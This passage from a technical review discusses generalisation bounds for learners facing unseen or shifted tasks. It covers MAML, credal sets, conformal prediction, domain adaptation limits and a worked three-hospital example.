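Meta-learning uses several tasks to prepare a model that can adapt quickly to another. In model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, the learner looks for starting parameters that give a low loss after one small training step on K records from the new task. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, show that, for any fixed starting parameters, the loss on a new task after this step differs from the average loss on the training tasks by at most

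4αG² × average distance from the new task to the training tasks + (M + 2αG²) × distance from the new task to the barycentre.

Both distances are total variation distances. The step size is α, gradient norms are at most G, and losses are at most M. The theorem also assumes that no single record has positive probability and that the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters, which excludes ordinary neural networks.

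The first term covers the change in the adaptation records. One might expect it to grow with K, since more records give more chances for the two tasks to differ. Fallah and colleagues avoid this by pairing records from the two tasks with the best coupling. Each of the K pairs differs with a probability equal to the distance, but each record contributes only 1/K of the training step, so K cancels. The second term is the basic bound for bounded losses, applied around the barycentre. (The adaptation step can carry the parameters slightly outside the region where G and M apply, which makes the constants larger.)

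Both distances include the spread, but no term measures it alone. The distance to the barycentre is at most ε plus the radius, and the average distance is at most ε plus the diameter. For the hospital with shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), both distances are 0.367. For the equal mixture, the distance to the barycentre is zero but the average distance is 4/15. Some penalty remains because the adaptation records come from a mixed population and may move the parameters to values that records from a single hospital would not.

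When a training task recurs, Fallah and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks as the learner gets more tasks or more records per task. The amount that a new task adds to the bound does not shrink this way, and it counts twice when the comparison is with the best starting parameters for that task. The bound also shows no benefit from adaptation, since a larger K never reduces it. Fallah and colleagues point out that giving more weight to training tasks that resemble the expected target would reduce the distances.

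The bound of Crammer and colleagues, which weights each source's distance by its share of the records, takes a simple form for classification. In that version, all sources have the same kinds of patient and differ only in their labels. If εᵢ bounds how often source i's labels differ from the target's, then with high probability

target error ≤ lowest error in the class + 2 × weighted average of εᵢ + sampling term.

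With disagreements of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5 and equal numbers of records, the middle term is 0.73. If the closest source supplies 80% of the records and the others 10% each, the term falls to 0.36, while the diameter of the sources stays the same. For squared loss, the theorem multiplies the average by six instead of two, because squared differences satisfy the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two.

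### Guarding against the worst source

Average training loss can hide a task on which the model does badly. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, therefore choose the starting parameters that minimise the largest loss on any training task. This also minimises the largest loss on any mixture of those tasks, because the loss on a mixture is an average of the losses on its parts and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Their theorem for a new task that is exactly such a mixture contains no spread term and no ε:

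new-task loss ≤ lowest achievable worst training loss + sampling terms.

The spread can still make the first term large, if no single set of starting parameters works well for every task.

A task here is a distribution over whole learning problems, each with its own records for adaptation and testing. A mixture of hospitals 1 and 2 therefore produces some problems entirely from hospital 1 and others entirely from hospital 2. This differs from a single hospital that admits both populations at once, which is the case where Fallah and colleagues' bound keeps a positive adaptation term. Without adaptation, the two kinds of mixture give the same average loss.

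In one experiment, the model had to learn a sine wave from five points. The training set had 95 tasks with small amplitudes and 5 with large ones, and the test covered the whole range. Minimising the worst loss reduced the mean squared error on the hardest test task from 3.89 to 2.82, while the average error rose from 1.02 to 1.09. Most of the test amplitudes lay in the gap between the training ranges. These tasks were not mixtures of the training tasks, so the theorem does not explain the result.

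Another experiment used handwritten characters, with 25 alphabets for training and 20 new ones for testing. When the model had to tell 20 characters apart after seeing one example of each, the robust method raised average accuracy on new alphabets from 67.6% to 74.3%, and accuracy on the worst alphabet from 49.7% to 58.4%. Part of this gain may simply come from sampling alphabets evenly, since ordinary MAML drew far more problems from large alphabets.

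### The diameter of a credal set

In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) represent the possible data distributions by a credal set built from several training datasets. One way to build it is to fit a distribution to each dataset, allow some contamination of each distribution, and include every mixture of the results. They assume that this set contains the distribution behind the new data, and leave guaranteeing this to future work.

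Suppose the learner trains on n records from one member P of the set and then faces another member Q. For error rates, with high probability,

error on Q ≤ lowest error in the class on P + estimation error + diameter of the credal set.

The estimation error shrinks as n grows, but the diameter does not. With 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the estimation error is at most about 0.046, and a hundred times as many records would lower that limit to about 0.005. Caprio and colleagues give versions of the bound for finite and infinite classes, and a simpler one for when some classifier makes no errors on P.

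The last term is the basic single-source bound with the diameter as the size of the shift, so the diameter has to cover both the spread of the sources and any distance beyond them. Adding mixtures does not increase it, since two mixtures are never farther apart than the two most distant sources. For the three hospitals, the diameter is 0.4. Allowing 10% contamination of each raises it to 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46, and instead allowing every mixture of their total-variation neighbourhoods of size 0.1 raises it to 0.6.

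Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, show how to measure the diameter when only the labels are uncertain. If several doctors label the same scans, for example, each doctor defines a joint distribution of scans and labels, and the credal set contains all mixtures of these distributions. By convexity, its diameter is the distance between the two most distant doctors. Because the scans are the same, this distance is the average, over scans, of the distance between the two doctors' label distributions. If each doctor always gives the same label to the same scan, the distance for a single scan is 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree, so the diameter is the highest rate of disagreement between any two doctors. For three doctors whose pairs disagree on 5%, 8% and 12% of scans, the diameter is 0.12.

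With ten doctors, about 375 scans are enough to estimate this figure to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The estimate is less useful when labels are partly random. Two doctors who each make independent random errors on 10% of yes-or-no cases have identical label distributions, so the distance between them is zero, yet they disagree on 18% of cases. Venkatesh and colleagues give a formula that sets the diameter equal to the disagreement rate here. The rate is only an upper bound on the diameter, as they state for random labels in general.

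They also prove that, for some credal sets of this kind, no learner can guarantee an error on Q less than half the diameter above the lowest possible error on P. The limit for learners without target data has the same factor of one half. Their result means that the excess error must grow in proportion to the diameter, but a factor of two remains between their limit and the guarantee.

When the patients differ as well as the labels, the diameter has no such simple formula. It is at least as large as both the greatest distance between two patient populations and the greatest average disagreement between two labellers in any one population. It is at most the sum of the two, and a further limit applies when the populations overlap little. Suppose two doctors disagree about every type 3 patient and agree about the rest. Their disagreement is 0.2 at hospital 1 and 0.6 at hospital 3, so the bounds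 on the diameter are 0.6 and 1, and its true value is 0.6. A small disagreement at the training hospital can thus become a large one where the disputed patients are common, an effect Venkatesh and colleagues call gating.

In a test on 40,000 pairs of synthetic distributions, built from 20 patient populations and 10 labellers, every true distance fell within the bounds. When only the population or only the labeller changed, the bounds were almost exact. When both changed and the labellers gave fixed labels, the upper bound was too high by 0.096 on average and the lower bound too low by 0.228. In further simulations, the error in the estimated disagreement fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records, as the theory predicts.

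Venkatesh and colleagues present the measured diameter as a replacement for a robustness setting that users would otherwise tune. It replaces the measurement of spread, but ε must still be assumed. If a new doctor's labels are not a mixture of the existing doctors' labels, the new doctor lies outside the set, and we cannot tell how far outside by measuring disagreement among the existing doctors.

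### Bounds on average error over tasks

Other bounds concern the average loss over a random target task, and Wang and colleagues distinguish these from bounds for one specific target. Some of these average-loss bounds assume that source and target tasks come from the same task distribution. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2022) allows the two task distributions to differ. In its example, each patient is a task, and an app learns to monitor health at a hospital that mostly treats heart and kidney failure. The app is then used at a hospital that specialises in gynaecology and fertility.

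They bound the difference between the training loss and the average loss on new tasks. One of their bounds measures the shift between the source and target task distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data that the two produce. Others use the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to a task. Neither measure contains a diameter. If the two distributions are identical, the shift is zero however much the tasks differ from one another.

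The choice between the two measures matters for unseen tasks. Suppose the target is always the hospital with shares (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which had no chance of being a source. The logarithm of the ratio of task probabilities is then infinite. The divergence between the data stays finite, because any set of patients from this hospital could also have come from one of the old ones. For a single patient, this divergence is about 0.3 in either direction.

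These bounds share a weakness with variability: a bad result at a rare hospital hardly changes the average.

### The three hospitals compared

The table applies the bounds to this classifier for two targets, the equal mixture and hospital 2. Each entry shows the bound's starting error, then the amount the bound adds to it. The sampling terms drop out because the classifier is fixed. The learner's class contains every possible classifier.

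| Bound | Equal mixture | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, without the spread term | 0.67 + 0 | 0.80 + 0 |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, as published | 0.67 + 0.80 | 0.80 + 0.80 |
| Sicilia and colleagues, equal weights | 0.67 + 0.40 | 0.67 + 0.40 |
| Fallah and colleagues, without adaptation | 0.67 + 0 | 0.67 + 0.27 |
| Collins and colleagues | 0.80 + 0 | 0.80 + 0 |
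| Caprio and colleagues, data from hospital 1 | 0.40 + 0.40 | 0.40 + 0.40 |

The bounds differ mainly in their starting points. A bound that starts from the average error under the target's own mixture weights adds nothing for a mixture of sources, because that average is already the target error. A bound that starts from the worst source's error also adds nothing, because no mixture can have a higher error. A bound that starts from a single source or from fixed weights must add a term, because the target may give more weight to hospitals where the classifier does badly. In the last row, this term must be at least 0.4, the full diameter, to cover hospital 2, because moving there from hospital 1 raises the error by that much.

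Collins and colleagues' approach gives 0.80 for both targets, as does Caprio and colleagues', so a bound that adds nothing is not necessarily lower. Collins and colleagues' approach requires labelled records from all three hospitals to find the worst error, whereas the credal bound requires labelled records from hospital 1 and an upper limit on the diameter.

The same reasoning improves the triangle-inequality bound on epistemic error. Every mixture of sources, like every source, lies within the radius of the barycentre. The bound can therefore use the nearest mixture instead of the nearest source, so ε only has to be as large as the distance from the target to that mixture. For a perfect pooling learner at the equal-mixture hospital, this lowers the bound from 8/15 to 4/15. At ε = 0.1, the guarantee for the three hospitals stays at 11/30 but now also covers targets between their neighbourhoods.

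## Does measured error grow with the neighbourhood?

Measured error grew with neighbourhood size in small experiments. Sloman and colleagues tested their results on a simulated regression problem and a classic dataset of iris flowers. They constructed the tasks themselves, so they could calculate or estimate how far each target was from the sources.

### Moving the target away from the sources

In the simulation, an outcome is the sum of two inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus random noise. The source tasks share the coefficients 0 and 1 and differ only in how noisy they are. The learner is a Bayesian linear regression whose prior centres both coefficients on zero. It updates this prior using one record from each of ten source tasks, then predicts the outcome in a target task where both inputs equal 1. Sloman and colleagues treat the approximation bias B as zero.

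The experiment used 500 simulations for each neighbourhood size ε. Each simulation picked one of the ten source tasks at random, drew a distance between zero and ε, and created a target at that distance by changing the source's coefficients but not its noise level. Epistemic error rose with ε and fell as the posterior gave more probability to the coefficients that had generated the source data. This fall is the expected effect of a smaller lack of convergence C.

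These are errors on typical targets, since the distance to the chosen source averaged only half of ε. The source tasks were also very similar. At these noise levels, two randomly drawn source tasks are only about 0.06 apart on average. The simulations never varied this distance, so they test the effect of neighbourhood size but not of spread.

A larger ε could raise the error in two ways. It could move the average target away from the average source, which increases the extent of shift D and with it the error margin. It could also make the targets more varied, which increases the chance of exceeding a given margin. Sloman and colleagues point out that the first experiment cannot separate these effects, so they ran another 500 simulations with a fixed margin. Every target now had coefficients 1 and 1 and drew its noise level from one fixed distribution, so D stayed the same. The learner's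 predictor was the source barycentre, so B and C were zero. In each simulation they measured the distance from the target to one randomly drawn source task and checked whether the error exceeded the margin. The error exceeded the margin more often when this distance was larger.

This result was almost guaranteed, because when the sources are close together, the barycentre is close to all of them, and the distance from the target to any source is nearly the same as the learner's error. The distance also describes a single target, whereas the ε in Corollary 3 has to cover every possible target. The test confirms that targets farther from a source have larger errors, but it provides little evidence about the probability in the corollary.

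All the distances in these simulations are upper estimates. Sloman and colleagues estimated the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 400 random draws and converted it with Pinsker's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the total-variation distance. For two normal distributions with equal noise, this bound is at least 25% too high, and the excess grows with the distance. For example, a source with coefficients 0 and 1 and a target with coefficients 1 and 1 are about 0.51 apart at the average noise level, but the estimate is 0.69. The upward trend holds because the estimate rises whenever the true distance does, but the size of the errors is less reliable.

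### Flipped labels

In the second study, the learner uses four measurements of an iris to predict which of three species it belongs to. Sloman and colleagues made ten source tasks by copying the data for 147 irises and changing each label with a fixed probability. They trained a multinomial logistic regression, a simple classifier that outputs a probability for each species, on all 1,470 records. They changed the target labels with a different probability. For each of 200 runs, they drew the two probabilities at random between 0 and 1, so the shift was large in some runs and negligible in others.

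Each target task assigns a given flower one species with certainty, either the original one or one of the other two. With α = 1/3, Sloman and colleagues compared how often the error exceeded the margin across the 147 flowers with the probability given in Theorem 1. The observed proportion was almost never higher than that probability and was often much lower.

Theorem 1 is false in general when there are three or more outcomes, and this test had three. But at α = 1/3 the test could not have revealed the flaw. Suppose the learner is perfect and there is no shift. If a label has probability q, a target that assigns it with certainty is at distance 1 − q from the barycentre, so the learner's error on that target is 1 − q. Let p be the probability of the most likely label. The variability is at least p(1 − p), and dividing by α² = 1/9 gives a stated probability of at least 9p(1 − p).

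- If p is at most 2/3, it lies between 1/3 and 2/3, so p(1 − p) is at least 2/9. The stated probability is then at least 2, which rules nothing out.
- If p is above 2/3, the most likely label gives an error below 1/3. Only the other two labels can give a larger one, and their total probability is 1 − p. The stated probability is more than six times this.

The stated probability is therefore never below the true one. This holds even with an imperfect learner or a shift, because the error can reach the larger margin only if the target is at least α from the target barycentre.

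A larger α would have exposed the flaw. If the three labels are equally likely, a perfect learner has an error of 2/3 on every target. At α = 0.6, the theorem gives a probability of 0.62, but the true probability is 1.

Sloman and colleagues report a few exceptions where the stated probability was close to 1, and they suggest that the approximation behind their confidence region is poor there. These exceptions should not occur under the design they describe, because a stated probability just below 1 requires p to be at least 0.87, so at most about 13% of targets can exceed the margin. The probabilities they give for the three target tasks also add up to more than 1, so their calculation may differ from their description.

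### When more source data makes things worse

Sloman and colleagues changed the coefficients in the regression problem and produced negative transfer, where more source data increases the error on the target. The table gives the average outcome when both inputs equal 1. Before the learner receives any data, its prediction is centred on 0.

| Source average | Target average | Effect of more source data on the prediction |
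|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Moves towards the target |
| −1 | 1 | Moves away from the target |
| 2 | 1 | Moves towards the target, then past it |

The experiment used 500 simulations for each number of source tasks. The looseness of the error margin was measured as C + D − e, where e is the actual error. It was at least D only in the two settings where negative transfer eventually occurs. With more source data, the predictor approached the source barycentre, the error approached D, and the looseness shrank.

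Much of this link is arithmetic. A learner that has fully learned the sources has an error of about D, as long as the targets vary little. Further learning will therefore eventually do harm if the current error e is below D, which is the same as the looseness, C + D − e, being greater than C. However, nobody can use the looseness as a warning, because calculating it requires the error on the target. Sloman and colleagues note that the error margin tracks error least well for the learners that most need to reduce their error.

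Estimating distances with Pinsker's inequality also distorts these results. In the second setting, the total-variation distance between source and target is about 0.83 at the average noise level, but the estimate is 1.38, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.

In the iris study, Sloman and colleagues compared a learner trained on one source task with a learner trained on all ten. They measured negative transfer as the second learner's error minus the first's, and fitted a linear model to predict it from D and the looseness of the first learner's margin. With D held constant, an increase of 0.1 in looseness went with only 0.006 more negative transfer (coefficient 0.06, standard error 0.004). At a given looseness, a larger shift went with slightly less negative transfer (coefficient on D −0.07, standard error 0.008).

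Even the small effect of looseness may be partly artificial. Both quantities subtract the first learner's error, so if that error happens to be low, both go up.

### Larger models and real data

A regression with two coefficients and a classifier for 147 flowers do not show how big these effects would be in a large neural network. Sloman and colleagues leave tests in higher dimensions to future work. Other researchers have measured errors under shift in larger models, though usually without knowing the total-variation distance between the datasets.

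*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* tests prediction sets on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, at five levels of severity. The method aimed for 90% coverage on clean photographs. On corrupted ones, average coverage was 79% at level 1, 59% at level 3 and 30% at level 5. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs with natural shifts, it was 80%.

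Coverage cannot fall by more than the total-variation distance, so these losses also give a lower bound on ε. The average distance between the corrupted and clean data must be at least 0.11 at level 1 and at least 0.60 at level 5. Even at the mildest level, this exceeds the 0.10 that stricter calibration can offset when a user needs 90% coverage. Recalibrating with labelled corrupted photographs restored the coverage, but at level 5 the average prediction set grew from about 3 labels to 339.

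Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, tested whether coverage errors grow with total-variation distance. They divided each of six datasets, covering aircraft noise, traffic speeds and the spread of epidemics, into several sources. They calibrated on the pooled sources and tested on random mixtures of them, so all the shift came from the spread among the sources. They measured the distance between distributions of conformal scores, which are single numbers and therefore much easier to compare than whole records.

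For each dataset they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger coverage error and 0 if there is no consistent trend. It was always positive but ranged from 0.37 for epidemics in Japan to 0.88 for one of the traffic datasets. One reason for the weak correlations is that total-variation distance does not depend on where two distributions differ. Coverage depends only on how many scores fall below the threshold, so a large difference that lies entirely on one side of the threshold does not change it.

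Forecasting errors can also grow steeply with the size of a shift. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) studies a type of neural network for sequences, whose typical error rose by 0.05 kW under small shifts and by 2.7 kW under extreme ones. But the shifts were graded by the size of the disturbance rather than by total-variation distance, so these figures don't show how much error grows per unit of that distance.

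### How loose are the bounds in practice?

The basic total-variation bound is often useless for images. Almost anyone can tell a photograph from a sketch, so the distance between photographs and sketches is close to 1, and the bound allows any error rate. To get informative bounds, researchers have therefore assumed smaller shifts or used narrower measures of distance.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) took the first approach in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*. They bound the error on every distribution within a chosen Hellinger distance of the source, which compares the square roots of probabilities and also runs from 0 to 1. Their formula uses only the source error and the distance, so it works for a network of any size. For a classifier with a 5% error rate and a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the bound is 12.9%, before allowing for uncertainty from estimating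 the source error on a sample. They report the first informative bounds of this kind for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Weber and colleagues compared the bounds with actual errors under 100,000 random changes in class proportions, using a set of small photographs and a set of Yelp reviews. The bounds held, but with a clear gap between them and the actual errors. Weber and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that random changes are unlikely to include the worst one, and that the bound also covers shifts that do more than change the class proportions.

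In another test the bound was nearly exact. The classifier was trained on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in green and 5 to 9 in red, and learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a share s of the digits have swapped colours and the classifier gets exactly those wrong, its error rate is s. The total-variation distance from the training data is also s, because no digit has the same colour in the original and swapped data. For a classifier with no errors on the training data, the Hellinger formula gives s as well. The close match shows that the worst case can happen, but not that it is common, because the test paired a classifier that relied on colour with a shift that reversed the colours.

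The second approach measures only the differences that could affect a particular classifier. A method proposed by Rosenfeld and Garg in 2023 trains a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the original one on source data and disagree with it as often as possible on unlabelled target data. The bound on the target error is the source error plus the increase in the critic's disagreement from source to target, with an allowance for sampling. The bound assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic.

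*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) modifies the method so that training pushes the critic less strongly to disagree where the source and target data overlap. The paper compares predicted with actual accuracy on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. In the table, a prediction is valid if the actual accuracy is at least as high as predicted. "Features" are a network's internal representation of an image or text, and "scores" are its outputs for each class before it converts them into probabilities.

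| Method | Average gap between predicted and actual accuracy | Valid predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, scores | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| Mishra and Liu, features | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| Mishra and Liu, scores | 11.9 points | 93.4% |
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 9.9% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 28.6% |

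The last two methods estimate accuracy from the classifier's own confidence and offer no guarantee. Their estimates are closer on average than the bounds but usually too high, which is the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether to use a model. The bounds err on the side of caution, by 12 to 28 percentage points. The tightest bound also failed for 6.6% of predictions, although Mishra and Liu set the allowance for sampling so that no more than 1% would fail.

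These figures exclude models trained to make source and target data look alike. For those models, the bounds based on scores were only 7 to 9 points from the actual accuracy on average, but about a quarter of them were invalid. Mishra and Liu suggest that when such training discards useful information, the two datasets look similar to the critic even though the classifier does badly on one of them.

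## Why are errors on unseen tasks harder to rule out?

A hospital that adopts a model may have supplied training records for it. It may instead be a new draw from the source task distribution, as when a network picks its pilot sites at random and later adds another at random. Or it may be an unseen task, one that this distribution could never have produced, such as a hospital abroad when the network covers only one country.

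At a hospital that supplied records, the modeller can set some aside and measure the error directly. With 10,000 patients set aside, a classifier's measured error rate will usually be within one percentage point of the true rate. For a new hospital drawn from the same population as the sampled ones, the sampled hospitals are the test data, so the number of hospitals matters as well as the number of patients. For an unseen task, the source records are evidence only if some assumption connects the new hospital to the old ones.

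Many papers call any task that was absent from training "unseen", including new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. A published guarantee for unseen tasks may therefore not cover a task from outside that distribution, such as one from a hospital abroad.

### Sampling from an environment of tasks

The usual model for new draws comes from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). In this model, an environment consists of all possible tasks and a probability distribution over them. The learner draws n tasks independently from this distribution, then m records from each task.

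The learner uses these records to choose a hypothesis space, a set of candidate predictors such as all the classifiers that use certain image features. A good hypothesis space contains an accurate predictor for most tasks in the environment. In earlier work that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, and that measure then helped it learn 2,600 others.

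Baxter's main theorem states that if n and m are large enough, then with high probability every hypothesis space the learner might choose satisfies

average best error on new tasks ≤ average best error on the sampled records + a,

where a is the desired accuracy. Both numbers have to be large because a million records from three hospitals are still only three draws from the environment. The required numbers are far from practical. For a = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem asks for about 130,000 tasks with at least 6,400 records each, even when there is only one hypothesis space to consider. If a model is already fixed and its error on each sampled task is known, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays, needs only 150 tasks to bound its average error this closely.

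The theorem also allows very bad results on some tasks, as Baxter points out. Markov's inequality limits how common they are. If the average best error is at most 5%, no more than 10% of tasks can have a best error of 50% or higher. Even on a task with a low best error, the learner needs records from that task to find the accurate predictor in its hypothesis space.

All of this assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the same distribution that will produce the next one. Suppose only large teaching hospitals volunteer for a study. Sampling more volunteers gives a better estimate of the error at teaching hospitals, but not of the error on an unseen task such as a rural clinic that would never have volunteered.

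### A guarantee for the next task

Baxter's theorem bounds an average over tasks, whereas *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) bounds the share of tasks on which a system performs badly. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by trial and error. A task here is a whole environment, such as a simulated robot with a particular mass and size. The user picks a required performance level, and the method calculates a lower limit on the probability that a finished policy will reach that level on the next task drawn.

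The method first runs the policy several times on each sampled task to compute a lower confidence limit on the policy's true performance there. Each limit is wrong with probability at most β. The method then counts how many sampled tasks have a limit below the required level. A binomial calculation turns this count into a statement about the whole task distribution, allowing for a few of the limits to be wrong. Kostas and colleagues had earlier assumed that the performance on each sampled task was known exactly.

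Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking robots and a robot that must visit coloured zones in a prescribed order. They set β at 0.0001 and the overall confidence at 99%. In every environment, the guaranteed share of tasks was below the share they measured in a much larger test of ten million runs.

The next table applies the theorem to the sample sizes from the robot experiments. It shows the strongest possible guarantee for a task that can only succeed or fail, when the policy succeeds in every run. The last column gives the share of tasks the guarantee could cover with the same number of samples if the success rates were known exactly.

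| Sampled tasks | Runs per task | Guaranteed success rate | Guaranteed share of tasks | Share with known success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 91% | 80% | 91% |
| 100 | 300 | 97% | 88% | 95% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 99% | 93% | 98% |

Even after 200,000 runs without a failure, the policy might fall short on 7% of tasks. Ruling out rare bad tasks requires sampling many tasks. If the success rate on each sampled task is known, it takes about 460 successful tasks in a row to show with 99% confidence that no more than 1% of tasks are bad, and about 4,600 for 0.1%.

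The guarantee covers only new tasks drawn from the distribution used for testing. Schnitzer and colleagues leave distribution shift, such as the move from simulated to real robots, to future work. The basic total-variation bound partly extends the guarantee to this case. Suppose each real task lies within ε of a simulated counterpart, and the counterparts follow the testing distribution. The success rate on each real task is then at most ε below the rate on its counterpart. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee in the last row of the table becomes a success rate of 94% on at least 93% of real tasks.

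However, ε has to cover a whole run, and small differences at each step add up. In an example from the same paper, the policy must take five steps without slipping. Raising the chance of a slip from 5% to 6% per step lowers the success rate from 77% to 73%. Over 1,000 steps, a distance of 0.001 at each step can produce a distance of 0.63 between complete runs.

### Dividing by a probability of zero

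A larger neighbourhood permits worse targets without making them more likely. In the May 2025 version of their paper, Sloman and colleagues argued that any ε above zero admits tasks the learner could not have met as sources, and so raises the chance of exceeding any given error margin. The bound in their corollary does grow with ε, but a higher upper bound does not mean a higher probability. For example, at ε = 0.1 a target could be (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which lies between hospital 1 and the pooled data. The pooled learner's error is 0.17 there, compared with 0.27 at hospital 1.

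There is also a gap in the step of the proof that reweights source tasks to represent the targets:

average of g(Q) over targets = average of g(Q) × q_T(Q)/q_S(Q) over sources.

Here g(Q) is any quantity that depends on the task Q, and q_T(Q) and q_S(Q) are the densities of Q under the target and source task distributions. If the target is always (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), then q_T is 1 for that hospital and q_S is 0, so the ratio q_T/q_S is undefined. No choice of weights can fix this, because an average over the three source hospitals contains no term for the new one.

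The April 2026 revision avoids the division by zero by requiring the source density to stay above some positive number on every possible target task. Every target is then also a possible source, so its distance to the nearest source is zero and the neighbourhood assumption holds for any ε, however close to zero. The corollary therefore covers new draws, including draws from a task distribution that weights hospitals differently, but not unseen tasks.

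The condition also excludes the simulations that Sloman and colleagues use to illustrate the corollary, because no source task had the targets' coefficients.

The triangle inequality has no such problem, because it compares distances and never divides by a density. It covers every unseen task in the neighbourhood, and the cost is an extra ε in the error. The same step works for a probabilistic guarantee. Pair each target with a source task that lies within ε of it, and let r be the largest factor by which any source becomes more common among these partners than it was among the sources. Then

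Pr(e ≥ α + ε + B + C) ≤ r × (mean squared distance from source tasks to the source barycentre) / α².

This adds one step to the earlier replacement for the corollary, because a target may be up to ε farther from the source barycentre than its partner is.

Suppose again that 99% of source hospitals have hospital 1's distribution and 1% have hospital 2's, and that the partners come in the same proportions, so r = 1. Targets don't need to match either distribution exactly. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.2, a perfect pooling learner has an error of 0.3 or more at no more than 4% of targets. This result still depends on assumptions about ε and the partners' proportions, which source data alone cannot confirm.

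### What a small neighbourhood permits

Even a tiny ε can allow a large error for one kind of patient, because total-variation distance limits how much an event's probability can change over the whole patient population. A doctor wants the probability of an outcome for patients like the one being treated.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients at the source have a rare condition, and 30 of those 100 develop a complication. If ε = 0.5%, the target can differ in about 50 of the 10,000 records. The complication could appear in 50 more of the patients with the condition, which would raise their risk from 30% to 80%. Or all 30 complications could disappear, which would lower the risk to zero.

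If a type of patient has probability p at the source, a shift of size ε can change the probability of an outcome for that type by up to ε/p. The most damaging shift keeps the number of these patients the same and changes only their outcomes. In the example, ε/p is 0.5, so a condition with a 50% risk of complications could have any risk from 0% to 100% after the shift. Once p is no larger than ε, the assumption guarantees nothing about the type, whatever its original risk, because the shift can replace every such patient.

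These changes cannot happen to all patients, because the average change, weighted by how common each type is at the source, is at most 2ε, or one percentage point in this example. So at most 2% of source patients belong to types whose risk changes by 50 points or more. But the assumption doesn't identify those types, and a small test at the target may miss them. Among 200 target patients, only about two would have a condition that affects 1% of patients.

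More detailed records make each description rarer. With 1,000 equally common descriptions, each has a probability of 0.1%, which is below ε. The neighbourhood then gives no guarantee for any individual description, although the average over all of them can barely change. Hospitals often describe patients by dozens of measurements, so nearly every complete description is this rare. A useful prediction for an individual needs a further assumption, for example that patients with similar measurements have similar risks.

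Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, studied a related effect in which learning a fact widens the range of possible probabilities, whatever the fact turns out to be. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, both with a 50% risk, and ε = 0.1. Before learning a patient's type, a doctor can place the risk between 40% and 60%. After learning it, the range is 30% to 70% for either type, so the doctor knows in advance that asking for the type will widen the range.

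Dilation requires the new range to contain the old one in every case. If the two types have risks of 90% and 10%, the ranges become 70% to 100% and 0% to 30%. Both are wider than the original 20-point range, but neither contains it, and the doctor has learned something useful. Dilation occurs when the information about a patient is too weak to make up for the smaller number of patients it describes.

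### Limits for learners without target labels

Unlabelled records from the target can show which kinds of patient it treats. Whether this is enough to learn an accurate classifier depends on what else the learner can assume. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three common assumptions:

- The source and target inputs are similar.
- Some classifier in the learner's class has a low error on both source and target.
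- The probability of each label for a given input is the same at both. This is known as covariate shift, because only the inputs change.

They proved that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, the other two don't guarantee successful learning. The result holds for every algorithm that has no labelled target examples.

The source and target inputs have to be similar. Suppose the source hospital treats only adults and the target hospital only children. Even if the correct treatment for any given patient is the same at both hospitals and some classifier is right about both groups, another classifier can agree with it on every adult and disagree on every child. We could not distinguish the two classifiers using the source data.

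The need for a classifier that works at both hospitals is less obvious. Source patients might all have even record numbers and target patients all odd ones. The learner's classifiers ignore record numbers, so none of them can tell the two groups apart, and the inputs count as similar under the H-divergence. If every even-numbered patient needs a drug and no odd-numbered patient does, the labels still follow a single rule. A classifier trained on the source then predicts that everyone needs the drug, which is wrong for every target patient.

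A small total-variation neighbourhood would exclude this example, because the two sets of patients share no record numbers and so are at distance 1. If ε applies to complete records, it also limits changes in the labels. The neighbourhood assumption is therefore strong enough to avoid the impossibility results without contradicting them, but unlabelled target data cannot confirm the part about labels.

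A common remedy for a change in inputs is to reweight the source records so that their mix of patients matches the target's. Ben-David and colleagues show that this is unreliable. They describe pairs of problems that look identical in the training data, but reweighting greatly improves the result for one and makes it much worse for the other.

The amount of data needed to rule out errors may also be impractically large. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assumed covariate shift, a strong relationship between source and target, and a small class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. Even so, the total number of records needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs increases. One reason is that small samples from a large domain rarely overlap. If there are a million equally likely patient descriptions, samples of 100 from each of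 two hospitals have only about a 1% chance of sharing one.

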